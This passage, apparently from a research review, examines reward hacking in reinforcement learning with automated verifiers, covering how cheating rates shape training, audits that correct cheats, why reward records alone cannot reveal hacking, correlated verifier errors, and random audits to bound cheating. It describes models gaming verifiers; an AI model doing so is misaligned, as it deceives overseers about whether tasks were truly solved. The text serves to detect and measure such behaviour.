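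Whether correctness falls depends partly on how common cheating is at the start. In simulations with simpler policies, Moya and colleagues fixed the initial acceptance rate and varied the share of accepted answers that were cheats. At 10%, correctness rose with the reward, at 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also finds that a verifier's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will go, because different kinds of consistent error can slow training, stall it or make it collapse.

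Audits reversed the trend in the digit task. Moya and colleagues checked accepted answers and added a correction that made cheats less likely, adjusted so that it didn't oppose the verifier's reward. Final correctness was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, which took an average of 72 checks. The correction can have an effect even when all the rewards in a group are equal, as long as the group contains both cheats and correct answers. If every answer is a cheat, the correction has no consistent direction either.

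The method worked less well when Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code, where cheating rose to 64.8% in their one run. This was not a direct replication, because their adaptation differed from the original method, which had made training collapse in that setting. But the result suggests that success on the digit task may not carry over to other tasks.

### What an all-correct rate near 100% can tell a monitor

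If every sample passes in almost every group, the verifier is accepting nearly everything and the reward provides little further training signal on these prompts. This pattern doesn't show whether the model has learned to solve the problems or to cheat the verifier.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose the verifier is perfect in one case and accepts some wrong answers in another, but each possible answer gets the same verdict in both. Training then produces the same distribution of rollouts, rewards and gradients in both cases, so an alarm based only on these records would go off equally often. A monitor therefore needs other information about correctness, such as the result of a stronger test or the judgment of a person who reads the answers.

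Agreement within a group adds little confidence. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in groups of eight. By a standard formula, eight verdicts then carry as much information as

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. The study covers ordinary mathematics answers and mostly concerns correct answers that the verifier rejected, so the number may not apply to cheating. The correlation could well be higher there, since rollouts that exploit the same flaw should all pass together.

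How a problem's pass rate rose can be more informative than how high it is. If a problem goes from hundreds of failures to unanimous success within a few steps, the new answers are worth checking for reward hacking, although legitimate learning can also be sudden. Reward variance is less useful for detecting an established hack, because it falls back to zero once every answer in the group uses the hack.

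Stable accuracy does not rule out cheating either. On the hardest third of 353 held-out LeetCode problems, models solved about 60% whether their training audited groups at random or audited those with the fewest passes first. But the models trained with random audits cheated on another 32%, compared with 0.04% for the others. Most of the cheating replaced failed attempts, so a count of honest solutions would not have revealed it.

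Applying a strong check to a random sample of passes can put an upper bound on the rate of cheating. If 300 randomly chosen passes contain no cheats, the true rate is probably below 1%. One pass from each of 300 groups is better evidence than eight from each of 38, because passes in the same group tend to share the same fault. The sample has to include unanimous groups, which the trainer may already have filtered out. It also has to be separate from audits that start with the groups with the fewest passes, because those audits check unanimous groups last.
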